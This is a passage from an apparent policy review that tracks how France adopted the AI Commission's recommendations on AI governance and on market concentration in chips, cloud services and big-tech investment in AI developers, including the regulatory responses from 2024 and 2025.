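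In 2025, the state converted its National Digital Council, an advisory body, into a Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, with Bouverot as one of two co-chairs. The new council has done some of the work on social effects by sponsoring a commission on generative AI and vulnerability, co-chaired by the computer scientist Serena Villata. The commission's report warned of risks as AI use spreads. Nearly half of the French population now uses generative AI regularly, according to CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*.

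Recommendation 23 has been partly adopted. An advisory council does not necessarily improve government coordination, and the Cour des comptes found that the governance of the national AI strategy had remained complex despite some improvements. It also noted that ministers had adjusted the strategy's third phase at a series of events between February and July 2025.

### Market concentration

The Commission feared that the companies that dominated earlier digital markets would dominate AI too. Nvidia supplied most of the specialised chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. They could also bundle AI with products that customers already used, or gain influence over young AI companies by financing them. The Commission cited Microsoft's links with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic. The chapter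 does not mention a smaller link of the same kind. About two weeks before the report came out, Microsoft had announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, the employer of Commission member Arthur Mensch.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, covers only part of this problem, because an AI company does not have to become a platform. In recommendation 25, the French AI Commission therefore asked for extra rules for AI. It also wanted competition authorities to consider which companies could enter or come to control a market, instead of relying on current market shares.

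France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into generative AI in February 2024, a month before the report. Its June 2024 opinion identified many of the same dangers as the report. It examined dependence on Nvidia's chips and software, cloud credits that tie start-ups to one provider, and the minority stakes that large technology companies take in AI developers. Such stakes can escape merger control because the investor does not formally take over the company. The authority asked for more transparency about them and urged the European Commission to consider bringing cloud services that give access to AI models under the Digital Markets Act. It mostly wanted regulators to make better use of their existing powers.

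A French law of May 2024 limited cloud credits and the fees providers charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, though the bill was already before Parliament when the AI Commission began its work. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the Digital Markets Act's strictest duties. Recommendation 25 has been partly adopted. The recommended monitoring is in place, but the rules so far deal mainly with the cloud and leave AI chips and investments in model developers largely to ordinary competition law.
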